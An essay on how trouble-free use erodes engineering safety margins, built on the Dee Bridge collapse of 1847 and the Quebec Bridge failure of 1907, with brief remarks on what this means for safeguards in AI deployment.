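# How past success erodes safety margins, from iron bridges to AI deployment

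## What a safety margin is and how success can reduce it

A safety margin is the gap between what a system can withstand and what its makers expect it to face. Bridges, aircraft and drug doses all have one, because nobody knows exactly how strong a piece of steel is or how heavy next year's traffic will be. Several historians of engineering and students of organizations have argued that the gap tends to shrink while things go well. After a design works, its makers build the next one longer, lighter or cheaper, or remove a protection that seemed to do nothing, until something breaks. Most of the evidence comes from iron and steel bridges and from the American space shuttle. Whether success erodes margins in the same way is now a question for driverless cars, AI agents that act without human approval, AI systems that prescribe medicine, and the release of new AI models.

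### A beam and its loads

Suppose the designer of a small road bridge calculates that a steel beam will fail at 100 tonnes and expects the heaviest truck to weigh 25. The beam's factor of safety is 4, which is the calculated failure load divided by the load the designer expects it to carry. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) explains that safety factors are multiplicative while safety margins are additive, so the beam's margin is the difference between the two loads, 75 tonnes. After ten years without trouble, the owner lets in 40-tonne trucks, and after another quiet decade, 60-tonne trucks.

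| Heaviest truck allowed | Heaviest truck carried before | Factor of safety | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tonnes | none | 4 | 75 tonnes |
| 40 tonnes | 25 tonnes | 2.5 | 60 tonnes |
| 60 tonnes | 40 tonnes | 1.67 | 40 tonnes |

The margin fell because the traffic changed while the beam stayed the same. It can also fall under the same traffic if the designer makes the next beam thinner. A beam that fails at 62.5 tonnes and carries a 25-tonne truck also has a safety factor of 2.5.

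The figure of 100 tonnes refers to one failure mode, or way in which a system can fail, say bending until the steel gives way. Other modes include buckling, twisting in wind, and fatigue (the growth of cracks under repeated loading). Each mode needs its own calculation and can have its own factor. In *Reference Guide on Engineering Practice and Methods*, Petroski gives the example of an aircraft with one factor against its wings breaking off and another against dents in its fuselage.

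Careful people miss failure modes too. Petroski retells Galileo's story about a long piece of marble stored on two supports, one at each end. Someone feared that it would crack in the middle and had a third support put there. When one of the end supports sank, half of the stone was left hanging out over the new support, and the marble broke there.

The last basic term is the range of validity, meaning the sizes, loads and conditions for which experience or testing has shown a design method to work. A change in size alone can take a design outside that range. If a builder doubles every dimension of a beam, its weight increases eightfold but its cross-section only fourfold, so the stress caused by its own weight doubles. A method that ignores this weight may give good answers for short beams but dangerous ones for long beams. Petroski makes the general point that designers can safely ignore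 some failure modes at one proportion and find them critical at another.

### The margin's two jobs

If engineers knew loads and strengths exactly, and trusted their theory completely, a safety factor barely above 1 would be enough. Hansson lists five things the extra strength has to cover: higher loads than the designer foresaw, worse material, an imperfect theory of how the part fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error.

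A safety margin covers known variation in load and material strength. Engineers can measure this variation by weighing trucks and testing samples of steel, and can often attach probabilities to the results, though data tend to be scarce at the extremes, where failures happen. The margin also covers failure modes that nobody has calculated, or that have been calculated badly. Imperfect theory, unknown mechanisms and human error can all make the calculation itself wrong, and Hansson doubts that any calculation could accurately adjust for that possibility. Engineers sometimes call the factor of safety a "factor of ignorance", and Petroski says this is only partly a joke.

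The beam shows how one safety factor can protect against both known and unknown weaknesses. Suppose the beam twists sideways at 50 tonnes, a weakness nobody has calculated. Its real safety factor is then 2 under 25-tonne trucks and 1.25 under 40-tonne trucks. Under a 60-tonne truck the beam fails, although the calculated factor is still 1.67. The designer chose a factor of 4 against bending, and for ten years it also protected the bridge against twisting without anyone knowing. This protection is uneven, because spare strength against weight may help little against rust or an earthquake.

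A large share of real collapses come from causes that design calculations leave out. Blockley (1977), in *Analysis of Structural Failures*, assessed 23 major structural accidents and found that human error of some kind was the dominant reason. Because the sample contains only accidents, it cannot show how often the same errors occurred in structures that stayed up. But *System Reliability*, a text from Aalborg University, also attributes most structural failures to human error. It adds that the models leave such error out and yield failure probabilities much smaller than those observed in practice. Beck, Rodrigues da Silva and colleagues try to correct this by adding a term to a design model for unexpected loads, unknown failure modes and general errors, though somebody still has to choose its value.

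Hansson tests the point on an imaginary ship whose builder presents a convincing plan to make it unsinkable. According to a risk analysis, lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit them anyway, because the analysis may be mistaken. This seems right for lifeboats, but the same argument would support almost any protection at almost any price, and designers have to set a limit somewhere.

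### What trouble-free use can show

After ten years without trouble, the owner of the bridge has a record of the trucks that crossed it and knows that this beam is not one of the very weak ones. The International Organization for Standardization's *Bases for design of structures. Assessment of existing structures* (2010) allows engineers to count satisfactory past performance towards the safety of an old structure if they have reviewed its critical details and inspection finds no significant damage. The period must also have been long enough for extreme loads to have occurred, the structure must remain durable enough after expected wear, and loads must not have grown significantly or be expected to. Even then, the assessment does not normally cover accidental loads such as earthquakes. Under these rules, the owner could use the first decade to support another decade of 25-tonne trucks, but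 not to justify allowing 40-tonne trucks.

ISO also works through a case in which new evidence rightly changes the estimate. A timber beam has a calculated failure probability of 0.0028, which may be too high to accept. Engineers put half of the average service load on it and measure a sag of 9 millimetres, which implies a stiffness of 37 gigapascals rather than the 30 they had assumed. Stiff timber tends to be strong, so they raise their estimate of its mean strength from 20 to 22 megapascals and narrow the spread around it. The failure probability drops to 0.00008, about a thirty-fifth of the original figure, and the beam now passes even though nobody has strengthened it. The numbers are simplified, and ISO restricts the new estimate to that one beam. The estimate improved because the engineers measured the sag. They would have learned very little from only seeing the beam survive half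 its usual load.

Survival alone is weak evidence even about known dangers. If the chance of failure at each crossing were 1 in 100, 100 safe crossings in a row would still happen more than a third of the time. Survival can be no evidence at all about a failure mode that nobody has calculated. Every crossing at 25 or 40 tonnes has the same outcome whether the beam twists at 50 tonnes or never twists. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering*, another Aalborg text, notes more broadly that because most structures do not collapse, engineers generally do not know how much reserve strength those structures really have.

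In *Success Through Failure*, Petroski asks what would have happened if the Titanic had missed the iceberg and kept crossing the Atlantic for years. He thinks rival companies would have copied the ship with lighter hulls and fewer lifeboats, spreading the weakness in its design to more ships.

In some systems, trouble-free use itself reduces the safety margin. Engineers of the early jet age did not think metal fatigue was relevant to airliners. Each safe flight improved the record of the de Havilland Comet, a British jet of the 1950s, but pressurizing the cabin also made cracks grow in the fuselage, until several aircraft broke up in the air.

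### Three accounts of erosion

Henry Petroski, a civil engineer and historian at Duke University, emphasized designers' confidence. In his 1985 book *To Engineer is Human*, he claimed that prolonged success "encourages lower margins of safety", which leads to failures and then to larger margins again.

Paul Sibly, who wrote a 1977 University of London dissertation on predicting structural failures, and his colleague Alastair Walker noticed that major bridge collapses happened about thirty years apart. In their account, engineers learn the limits of a design, but the next generation inherits the design without that knowledge.

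In *Challenger* (1988), the organizational researchers William Starbuck and Frances Milliken traced the loss of safety margins to organizations themselves, where engineers and managers pursue partly conflicting goals and settle on a little less caution after each success. They called this fine-tuning and argued that it lowers the odds of success until a serious failure stops it.

These accounts can all be true, but they imply that margins shrink at different speeds and under different conditions. Overconfidence can ruin a design within a single career, and eminent designers may be the most prone to it. Forgetting requires a change of generation. Bargaining requires neither overconfidence nor a new generation, and could reduce a margin within a few years even among people who remember why it was there.

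### The case for smaller margins

On a rival reading of the same history, shrinking margins are mostly a sign of engineers learning their trade. An untested design starts with a generous margin because its makers know little about it. In the mid-nineteenth century, the theory of iron bridges was still at an early stage, and a responsible engineer had to compensate by using extra iron. Better theory, materials and methods of analysis then remove some of the ignorance that the margin was there to cover. Petroski, despite his warnings, counts these among the "good reasons" for lowering a factor of safety. Excess strength also has drawbacks, including weight: in a long-span bridge, the steel itself may account for over 80% of the total load.

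Robert Stephenson dropped a protection for sound reasons when he built the Britannia Bridge in Wales, finished in 1850. He planned to carry trains through huge wrought-iron tubes and built tall towers for chains that would help hold the tubes up. The tubes turned out to be very stiff. *Success & Failure* (Petroski, 2007) recounts that they barely bent under a line of locomotives assembled as a test, and Stephenson left the chains out. The bridge carried trains for more than a century, until a fire damaged the tubes beyond repair.

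Toxicologists routinely make this kind of adjustment. To set a safe human dose, they commonly take the highest dose that did no observed harm to animals, divide it by 10 because people may be more sensitive than animals, and divide by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others. An animal dose of 100 milligrams per kilogram becomes a human limit of 1 milligram per kilogram. Standard advice in the field permits smaller divisors as uncertainty falls. Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, accept this but note that research may show humans to be far more sensitive to a substance than rats are, in which case the first divisor should be larger than 10. Since new knowledge can justify either a larger or a smaller margin, a margin that only shrinks as experience accumulates deserves scrutiny.

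A lower factor of safety therefore doesn't prove carelessness. One owner loads the beam to 60 tonnes under controlled conditions, measures how it bends and twists, and then admits 40-tonne trucks. Another owner admits the same trucks because nothing has happened in ten years. Both now have a calculated factor of 2.5, but the first owner's test would have revealed the twisting.

### Four questions for judging a case

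Engineers can often calculate whether a bridge's safety margin has fallen. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) sorts the methods of safety engineering into inherently safe design, safety reserves, systems that fail safely, and procedural safeguards. Of these, only reserves are easy to measure in units such as tonnes. In AI deployment, a safeguard is any test, filter, restriction or human check meant to prevent harm from a system, and most are procedural. A company may drop one safeguard and add another in the same month, so whether overall protection fell is a matter of judgement.

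Success-driven erosion occurs when people reduce a safety margin because earlier use was trouble-free, or when that record reassures them that the reduction is safe. Margins also fall because money is short, a competitor is catching up, someone makes an arithmetic error, or a good test shows that the old margin was excessive. A collapse with one of those causes may be just as deadly, but it does not support the claim that success breeds failure.

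A good safety record applies to the loads and settings that produced it. Longer spans, heavier trucks or a different kind of user can move a system outside the range where that record is valid. The people relying on the record may not notice, since nobody knows exactly where the range ends until something fails.

The last question is whether people discounted warnings. The physicist Richard Feynman gave an example of how this can happen in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the 1986 report on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers build a bridge to carry three times its expected load, but under the expected load a crack runs one-third of the way through a beam. Feynman wrote that this bridge had "no safety factor at all", because its designers had not meant the beam to crack. An optimist might still claim a safety factor of three, arguing that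 the crack would have to be three times as deep to bring the bridge down.

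## The Dee Bridge, 1847, and Petroski's thesis that success breeds failure

On 24 May 1847 a passenger train leaving Chester, in north-west England, fell through an iron railway bridge over the River Dee, killing five people. The bridge had carried traffic for about six months. Its designer, Robert Stephenson, was also working on the Britannia Bridge. Engineers had been building bridges of the Dee bridge's type since about 1830. *The Design and Collapse of the Dee Bridge* (1994), a chapter of Petroski's book *Design Paradigms*, is subtitled "A Paradigm of Success Masking Error".

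### Cast iron with wrought-iron ties

A train on a beam squeezes its top and stretches its bottom. Cast iron resists squeezing well but stretching badly, so Stephenson's girders had a much larger flange (the flat strip along the edge) at the bottom than at the top. Foundries could not usually cast beams longer than about 35 feet, so for longer spans builders bolted several castings end to end, which left joints that could open under tension.

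Wrought iron takes tension well, but it cost more than cast iron, so builders used it sparingly, as flat bars fixed along the cast iron. On the Dee bridge these bars, called ties, ran low along the middle casting and sloped up to brackets on top of each end of the girder. When a train bent the girder, the ties were supposed to tighten, take some of the tension and keep the joints shut. Petroski (2007) explains in *Why Things Break* that they were also meant to save the bridge from total collapse if the cast iron broke.

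The ties did neither job. After the collapse, government investigators found them loose and concluded that they had slackened as the bridge bent. Tight ties may have been worse. Grace's Guide's *Dee Railway Bridge* attributes the fault to the brackets, which held the ends of the ties well above the level at which the iron is neither squeezed nor stretched. On this account, a tightening tie bent the girder in the same direction as the train did and added to the stress in both flanges.

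The track lay on oak joists that rested on the inner bottom flange of each girder, so every train also twisted the girder by pulling on one side of it. The foundry had tested the girders with the load spread evenly across both sides.

### A longer span and a thinner margin

Trussed girders served well for more than fifteen years. According to Petroski, engineers used them for longer and longer spans with lower and lower factors of safety, though his essay gives no figures for the earlier bridges. *Design Complacency* (Velez, 2013), a graduate student's case study that draws on the engineering literature, puts the Dee bridge's factor of safety at about 1.5 for the cast iron alone. Stephenson expected the ties to raise it to an acceptable level, but he had no precise way to calculate how much they would add.

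At the inquest, the engineer Henry Robertson said that the established rule was to load a girder to no more than a third or a quarter of its breaking weight (a factor of safety of 3 or 4), and that larger girders should have a higher factor. He put the safe load for a pair of Dee girders at 37 tons hung from the middle of the span, and converted the actual loads to equivalent loads at that point.

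| Load | Equivalent weight at mid-span | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Timber platform, rails and chains | 9.65 tons | 9.65 tons |
| Engine and tender | 32 tons | 41.65 tons |
| Stone ballast added on the day of the collapse | 12.5 tons | 54.15 tons |

If 37 tons was a third of the breaking weight, the factor of safety was about 2.7 under an ordinary train and about 2 once the ballast was added. Robertson assumed in his calculations that the train was standing still and the ties did no harm, though he thought vibration added a good deal to the strain. He made the calculations after the bridge had fallen, but by his figures it did not meet the customary rule from the day it opened.

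Stephenson first planned five arches on heavy masonry piers, but the riverbed seemed too weak to carry them, so he changed to three spans of 98 feet on two piers. Velez reports that these were nearly 10 feet longer than any trussed girder then in existence. The bending caused by an evenly spread load grows with the square of the span, so the extra length would have increased it by about a quarter in a girder of the same cross-section. The formula Stephenson used for the breaking load came from tests on much shorter girders loaded at the centre, so he was applying it outside its range of validity, as defined in the previous section. According to Velez, he still chose cast-iron girders because his earlier bridges had worked and the material was cheap.

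The best evidence that past success reassured anyone concerns General Charles Pasley, whom the National Transport Trust's *Dee Bridge, Chester* describes as the first Railway Inspector. He passed the bridge in the autumn of 1846, although he disliked this kind of trussing. In American Scientist (2004), Petroski quotes the engineer James Sutherland, who says that Pasley "virtually admitted" approving it because so many apparently successful ones already stood. This is close to a textbook case of success eroding a safety margin, since Pasley had technical objections to the longer bridge but was reassured by the record of shorter ones. However, the words are Sutherland's, and Pasley had good reason to appeal to common practice after a bridge he had approved killed five people.

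### Six months in service

At the bridge's inauguration, three linked trains weighing roughly 90 tons together crossed it safely, a far heavier load than it would carry on an ordinary day. Such public ceremonies were often the only full-scale test a bridge received. They showed that it could carry a heavy load once, but not what thousands of lighter loads would do to it.

Before the bridge was complete, workers found a crack in one of the castings. Stephenson took it for a manufacturing defect, had the girder propped and ordered a replacement. This was a reasonable explanation for a single crack, since cast iron was known for hidden flaws, but it meant that nobody asked whether the design was overloading the iron.

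Painters working under the bridge noticed how far the girders sank when trains passed. They measured 3 to 5 inches, and one man with a ruler recorded 5½ inches on a girder that later broke and had to be replaced. In the foundry tests, the girders had sunk by at most 2½ inches. The painters could not interpret their measurements as evidence that something was wrong. Stephenson and his staff could have, but they apparently never heard about the measurements, although the bridge's vibration was common knowledge.

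On the morning of 24 May Stephenson inspected the bridge. Cinders from locomotives had recently set fire to a bridge on another line, and he worried about his own timber deck. He ordered five inches of broken stone to cover it, which added 18 tons by the official estimate and 25 by Robertson's. Like the third support under Galileo's marble, the stone guarded against one kind of failure but made another more likely.

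Six trains had crossed that day before the workers spread the stone. The next one left Chester at about a quarter past six in the evening. In the summary report reproduced by the University of Liverpool, the driver says he felt the bridge sink under him on the third span. He put on full steam and got the engine across, but the carriages fell into the river behind him. Only the outer girder of the pair had given way. By Velez's account, the driver went on to the next station, raised the alarm and came back over the bridge on the other track to stop further trains.

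### The inquest and the royal commission

Stephenson told the inquest that the train had left the rails and struck the girder sideways. Other leading engineers backed him, including Joseph Locke. Hansard's *Railway Accidents* records that Locke also thought iron bridges objectionable wherever brick or stone was available. Eyewitnesses contradicted the derailment theory, as did the government's investigators, Captain John Simmons of the Royal Engineers and the civil engineer James Walker. The investigators held that the tender had come off the rails because the bridge was already falling. They also reported that heavier trains had crossed several times, and concluded that under heavy and repeated loads "girders of cast iron suffer injury, and their strength becomes reduced".

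The jury returned a verdict of accidental death and did not find Stephenson negligent. It added, unanimously, that the girder had broken because its strength was "insufficient to bear the pressure of quick trains passing over it". The eleven remaining girders came from the same pattern and were equally weak. The jurors had also heard evidence of more than a hundred similar bridges in use or under construction, and they considered all of them unsafe. The foreman, Sir Edward Walker, asked Stephenson whether he meant to alter the design. Stephenson replied that he would make certain changes to appease the public, and Walker said he would not travel over the bridge.

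The collapse changed practice, quickly at first. Most railway companies answered a government circular by sending in plans of their iron bridges, which are listed in The National Archives' *Railway Commissioners Returns and Plans of Iron Bridges*. Thorpe's *An early railway disaster in the parliamentary papers* describes how companies propped up similar bridges, including Stephenson's bridge over the Ouse at York, and later replaced them with stronger designs. At Chester the railway put a timber framework under the surviving girders, dividing each long span into three short ones. A newspaper account of the new inspection, which Grace's Guide reprints, gives a maximum deflection of three-sixteenths of an inch under loaded trains at up to forty miles an hour.

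A royal commission on iron in railway structures broke full-scale girders in tests and confirmed in its 1849 report that repeated loading weakened cast iron. According to Velez, it found that beams that were generally strong under a stationary load failed within 900 cycles. The railway engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel agreed that cast-iron bridges were faulty, but he did not welcome the inquiry and complained that new regulation would hold the industry back.

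### Buckling or fatigue

Engineers still disagree about what broke the girder, but in recent decades the usual answer has been sideways buckling. If you stand a thin ruler on its edge between two books and press down hard, the top edge slips sideways long before the ruler snaps. According to UNC Charlotte's *Bridge Failure Cases*, which follows Petroski's 1994 book, the sloping ties squeezed the Dee girder lengthwise, and its narrow top flange behaved like a slender column and bowed out of line. The off-centre load from the joists would have encouraged the girder to twist. Engineers Ireland's *The 30-year failure cycle* gives the same diagnosis.

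Peter Lewis of the Open University proposed metal fatigue instead. The girders had a decorative hollow moulding, borrowed from carpentry, where the upright part met the bottom flange. Lewis and his colleague Colin Gagg made a scale model of the section in clear polymer, loaded it on one side as the joists had loaded the original, and examined it under polarized light, which makes stress visible. Stress was highest at the sharp corners of the moulding. A small flaw there could have grown into a crack that lengthened with each train until an ordinary load broke the girder.

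Buckling explains why the bridge that fell was the longest of its type, since a longer beam buckles at a lower load. It also fits the timing, since the bridge collapsed under the first train to cross after the ballast was added. But the official report, as summarized in Mirli Books' *Brunel's GWR skew bridge at Hanwell III disaster*, held that even with the extra stone the bridge was carrying no more than it had carried before. If that is right, something must have weakened in the meantime, and a growing crack and slackening ties are both obvious candidates.

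The evidence is mixed. A local publican, watching from another bridge about 700 yards away, testified that he saw a crack open from the bottom of the girder, which is consistent with fatigue. Robertson examined the broken pieces and found metal bulging at the top, which he took as proof that the top flange had crushed first. The polymer model shows where a crack would probably have started, but not that there was one. Parts of the girder were lost in the river, and Petroski doubts that anyone can now determine the cause.

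Whether the girder buckled or broke from fatigue affects how much the Dee supports Petroski's thesis. If it buckled, the extra length made a harmless weakness deadly, and the shorter bridges could have stood for decades without showing it. If it broke from fatigue, any older bridge with the same moulding was losing strength under every train, and the fault would eventually have appeared without any increase in span. The earlier bridges' good record was misleading in both cases, but lengthening a proven design caused the collapse only if the girder buckled.

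### What Petroski argued

Petroski wrote about this pattern for nearly thirty years. In *To Engineer Is Human* (1985), he argued that a mistake shows engineers something specific to avoid, while a success supports little more than doing exactly the same thing again, and even that is risky. In a passage that the book-notes site Novel Investor quotes, he imagines a bridge that happens to have flawless steel, good upkeep and light traffic. A second bridge built from the same drawings may have none of those advantages.

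A good record can therefore hide an error, which is the point Petroski used the Dee to make. By 1994 he had developed this idea into a cycle, which he described in *Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs*, another chapter of *Design Paradigms*. Success emboldens designers to attempt more daring projects, until a colossal failure surprises everyone. Engineers then become conservative and turn to new kinds of structure, which do well because their designers work from fundamentals and take little for granted. As the new form matures, engineers forget the caution that made it work. In *Patterns of Failure*, Petroski (2006) partly blames human intelligence and human nature, so he did not expect better materials or mathematics to end the cycle.

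*Success Through Failure* (2006) focuses more on imitation. A design often succeeds because its maker thought hard about how it could fail, but people who copy it may see only that it works and remove parts whose purpose is no longer obvious. Petroski's main example is the suspension bridge. John Roebling gave his bridges heavy decks, stiffening trusses and stay cables to resist the wind. Later designers gradually reduced or removed these features, as Petroski (2007) describes, until the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1940.

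Petroski combined these ideas in a story in which the Titanic misses the iceberg and rivals copy it with fewer lifeboats. In the version he told in a lecture, reported in Northwestern Engineering's *Success and Failure in Engineering* (2012), every safe crossing would have strengthened the belief that the ship was unsinkable. The copies would have kept its faulty bulkheads, and sooner or later one of them would have hit an iceberg. He thought decades of success, or even a few years, could wipe out a century of lessons.

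Lifeboats are a well-chosen example because a ship that never sinks never uses them, so a long run of safe voyages makes them look unnecessary. The story shows what Petroski thought would happen and why, but it is weak evidence for his thesis. The real Titanic sank on its first voyage, and he had to invent the behaviour of the imaginary shipbuilders.

His 2012 book *To Forgive Design* goes beyond design to the larger context in which accidents occur, according to the publisher's description reproduced in Designers & Books' *To Forgive Design*. One of his cases, the Point Pleasant Bridge between West Virginia and Ohio, resembles the imaginary road bridge with ever heavier trucks. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *No Success Like Failure*, engineers designed it in 1926 for cars weighing 1,500 pounds, but by 1967 the average car weighed three times as much. That year a crack an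 eighth of an inch by a quarter, in a link that no inspector could see, brought the bridge down and killed 46 people. The margin had shrunk because people kept using the same bridge as cars got heavier, not because anyone had stretched or copied a design.

### The objection that he chose collapses

Collapses are a poor sample for showing that success is dangerous. The spans of almost any successful type of bridge grow over time, so a historian who looks back from a famous disaster will nearly always find years of good service and increasing length, whether or not either contributed to the collapse. Petroski wrote about the Dee bridge because it fell, but the jury at Chester heard of more than a hundred others like it. He also describes the George Washington Bridge of 1931, a bold extension that worked. It nearly doubled the record span and had no stiffening truss, but its great weight kept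 it steady.

However, the hundred other trussed bridges are weaker counterevidence than they seem, because companies propped and then replaced many of them, so we can't know whether those would have lasted. Clear examples are also enough to show that success can hide an error, and the Dee is one. Its girders passed a 90-ton test and carried traffic for months while their ties did little or no good.

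Petroski's larger claim, that success leads designers to cut their margins, needs more than examples to support it. A fair test would list the factor of safety of every trussed railway bridge in order of construction, including those that stood, along with each designer's reasons for choosing it. Petroski says the factors fell. Pasley's remark is the most direct evidence about motive, but it concerns approving a bridge rather than designing one. The published record of the Dee failure supports the modest claim well and the larger one only in part.

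### The objection from scale and ignorance

A simpler explanation is that nobody understood the girders. Bridgeforum's *Bridge Failure Database* lists the cause of the collapse as "limited knowledge". Sutherland thought it wrong to blame any individual for what he called "group myopia" among the most distinguished engineers of the day. The same may be true of other collapses. The bridge-engineering blog Happy Pontist (2010), in *Failed Bridges*, cites the engineer Joachim Scheer, who found hardly any collapse that more detailed calculation would have prevented. Scheer thought that the calculations had usually left out the possibility that proved fatal, or that someone had been grossly rash. If so, the Dee bridge fell because a longer girder failed in a way its designers didn't know was possible, and their state of mind made no difference.

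Scale and ignorance explain how the girder could break, but they explain less well why able engineers trusted it. Engineers knew no more about buckling in 1830 than in 1846, and the usual protection against such ignorance is a generous factor of safety. Robertson's rule called for a factor of 3 or 4, and more for large girders. The Dee bridge fell short of that because Stephenson counted on the ties for extra strength that he could not calculate. His main reason for trusting them was that shorter bridges with similar ties were still standing. Petroski's account can apply even if Stephenson was not careless, because the good record of those bridges had replaced an analysis that nobody could do.

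Pasley had objections to the trussing, and according to Grace's Guide, critics attacked both the long cast-iron span and the arrangement of the ties before the bridge fell. A more cautious engineer would have faced the same weak riverbed and might still have needed long spans. But he could have had the foundry test one girder by loading it on its inner flange, as the joists would, before relying on twelve.

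## The Quebec Bridge, 1907

On 29 August 1907 the southern half of an unfinished railway bridge over the St Lawrence River, near Quebec City, fell in no more than fifteen seconds. Of the 86 people working on it, 11 escaped. The bridge's safety margin had shrunk on paper four years earlier, in amendments that the Canadian government approved, whereas Henry Robertson worked out how thin the Dee bridge's margin was only after that bridge had fallen. The *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908), by a Royal Commission of three engineers, gives the history of the amendments and includes many of the letters behind them.

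### The cantilever and the Forth Bridge

A cantilever bridge is like two diving boards reaching towards each other. On each side of the river, an anchor arm runs from the main pier back to the shore, where anchors hold its end down. A cantilever arm extends from the same pier over the water, and a shorter suspended span fills the gap between the two cantilever arms. The weight stretches the members along the top of the arms and squeezes the ones along the bottom, called the lower chords. Builders can work outwards from each bank without scaffolding in midstream, but every piece they add at the far end squeezes the lower chords near the pier harder.

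The cantilever owed its popularity to the Forth Bridge in Scotland. As Petroski explains in American Scientist, the engineer Thomas Bouch lost the commission for the Forth Bridge after his Tay Bridge blew down in 1879. His successors, John Fowler and Benjamin Baker, replaced his light suspension design with a massive steel cantilever meant to look as if it could withstand anything. It was an immediate success, and engineers around the world began choosing cantilevers to carry heavy trains over wide rivers.

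The Quebec designers adopted the Forth Bridge's form but not its method of construction. The Forth's main compression members were nearly solid sections built up from plates, which American bridge works could not have made without changing their equipment. American firms instead used flat parallel ribs tied together by latticing, a zigzag of light bars. According to the Royal Commission's *A Comparison of the Design for Certain Chords of the Quebec Bridge* (1908), an appendix to the main report, latticed columns had served well for twenty-five years, and designers had come to settle their details entirely by practical rules, which came from much smaller bridges.

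### From 1,600 to 1,800 feet

The Quebec Bridge Company asked for tenders in 1898 for a bridge with a main span of about 1,600 feet. It hired Theodore Cooper, an eminent New York engineer, to judge them, and in 1899 he recommended the design of the Phoenix Bridge Company of Pennsylvania as the "best and cheapest". After further borings in the riverbed, he advised lengthening the span to 1,800 feet, almost 100 feet longer than the Forth Bridge's. The piers would then stand nearer the shore, in shallower water and away from the worst of the ice, and builders could finish them at least a year sooner. The bridge was to carry two railway tracks, two trolley tracks, two vehicle lanes and two footpaths, according to ENR's *Construction History*.

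Cooper estimated that the changes would add only $200,000 to the cost if the company also modified its specifications. He had recommended the longer span on the assumption that he could raise the permitted stresses, so his proposal combined a record span with a thinner safety margin.

### The stresses Cooper permitted

The company's chief engineer, Edward Hoare, had written the specifications in 1898, mostly by copying the government's general rules for steel bridges. Cooper amended the specifications in June 1903. He assumed less wind and heavier trains, and he allowed each square inch of steel to carry more force.

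Cooper's formula for the allowable stress under ordinary loads was 12,000 × (1 + minimum load ÷ maximum load), in pounds per square inch. A member whose minimum load was three-quarters of its maximum could be stressed to 21,000, about the highest figure he proposed to use. For extreme conditions, which he thought would never occur, the limit was 24,000. The Royal Commission compared these limits with those for other large cantilever bridges, including the Forth.

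| Compression, in pounds per square inch | Forth | Quebec, ordinary loads | Quebec, extreme loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted stress | 17,000 | 21,000 | 24,000 |
| Lowest specified strength of the steel | 76,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Strength divided by permitted stress | 4.5 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

The last row compares only the strength of the material. A whole column can buckle at a much lower stress, so its true factor of safety is smaller.

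The designs of two earlier American cantilever bridges allowed a stress of 21,000 pounds per square inch from the bridge's own weight, but only half as much from traffic. At Quebec, about two-thirds of the stress in the main members came from the bridge's weight. The older rule would have limited the total stress in such a member to 15,750 pounds per square inch, with 10,500 from weight and 5,250 from traffic, each half of its allowance. Cooper's ordinary limit was 21,000, a third higher.

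The steel's safety margin was also smaller than Cooper supposed. He apparently expected its elastic limit, the highest stress from which it would spring back, to be 32,000 pounds per square inch. In full-size tests, the bridge's eyebars, the flat bars that carried the tension, reached that limit at 28,000. The commissioners thought the limit for the plates in the compression members might not be much above 27,000, only an eighth more than the maximum stress Cooper allowed.

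The commissioners were somewhat inconsistent about how unusual Cooper's stresses were. In one appendix they described them as in harmony with the most advanced practice of the time, and no higher than those New York City had adopted for its great bridges. In another they called the limits for ordinary loads unprecedented. The closest parallel, New York's Blackwell's Island bridge, was still being designed and built, so it had no record of success. The commissioners did accept that so long a span justified the highest safe stresses, since the bridge must also carry the weight of any extra steel. But Cooper lacked evidence of how much stress was safe for columns of this size.

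In a July 1903 report, Robert Douglas, the government's bridge engineer, criticized the high stresses. His superior sided with Cooper, and Douglas had no further authority over the project. The government then proposed to hire another bridge engineer to check the drawings. Cooper protested: "This puts me in the position of a subordinate, which I cannot accept." He travelled to Ottawa, and a new order left the technical decisions to him in practice. The check he rejected was very similar to one that the British engineer Alfred Pugsley suggested in the 1960s. Invention & Technology's *How Engineers Lose Touch* describes Pugsley's proposal to give the chief engineer of any pioneering project a senior "sparring partner" whose comments he could not ignore.

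### The underestimated weight

A designer must estimate a bridge's weight before calculating its stresses. Once the drawings exist, the designer can add up the actual weight and correct the estimate. Peter Szlapka, the Phoenix company's designing engineer, estimated the weight of the 1,800-foot bridge but did not correct it. Readers can trace the growth in weight from the Royal Commission's figures.

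| Stage | Steel in the whole bridge |
|---|---|
| Tender for the 1,600-foot span, 1899 | 51.4 million pounds |
| Szlapka's estimate for the 1,800-foot span, April 1904 | 62.7 million pounds |
| Weight calculated from the finished drawings | 73.3 million pounds |
| Actual weight | 74.1 million pounds |

ENR attributes the error to a failure to recalculate the stresses after the span grew. According to the commissioners, the engineers did calculate stresses for the longer span in 1904, but they used a weight that was too low.

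The bridge was 18% heavier than the April 1904 estimate. Suppose a lower chord was meant to carry exactly 21,000 pounds per square inch, with 14,000 from the bridge's weight and 7,000 from other loads. If the extra weight was spread evenly, the stress from the bridge's weight rises to about 16,500 and the total to about 23,500, which is 12% over the limit. Cooper put the increase in total stress at 7 to 10%, which gives 22,500 to 23,100. Under extreme loads, that increase would raise the stress from 24,000 to between 25,700 and 26,400, very close to the stress at which the plates might no longer spring back.

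Early in 1905, the drawings for the anchor arm were nearly complete, little steel had gone through the workshop, and erection had not begun. Adding up the weights then would have shown that the estimate was too low while the mistake was still fairly cheap to fix. Cooper had checked Szlapka's estimate, but only against other figures from Szlapka. He learned of the error from an inspector's report of February 1906, when six of the ten sections of the southern anchor arm were already standing. He believed that nothing could be done and that the stresses were still safe, and he let the work continue. The specifications required the assumed weight to be no less than the actual weight. The commissioners thought this error alone would have condemned the finished bridge, even if its lower chords had been properly designed.

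### Three weeks of bent steel

Some of the chords had been slightly wavy since they left the workshop, and the commissioners did not think those early bends were serious. In mid-July 1907 the builders began extending the suspended span from the end of the cantilever arm, and the stresses near the pier rose quickly.

On 6 August Norman McLure, a young inspector who reported to Cooper, wrote that two ribs were out of line at a joint in the lower chord. Cooper asked how they had been bent. John Deans, the Phoenix company's chief engineer, blamed the workshop. McLure was sure the bend had appeared under load, because he had inspected the pieces before the crew put them up. Cooper thought a beam might have struck them. The letters continued for three weeks while the crew kept adding steel and the inspectors found more bends.

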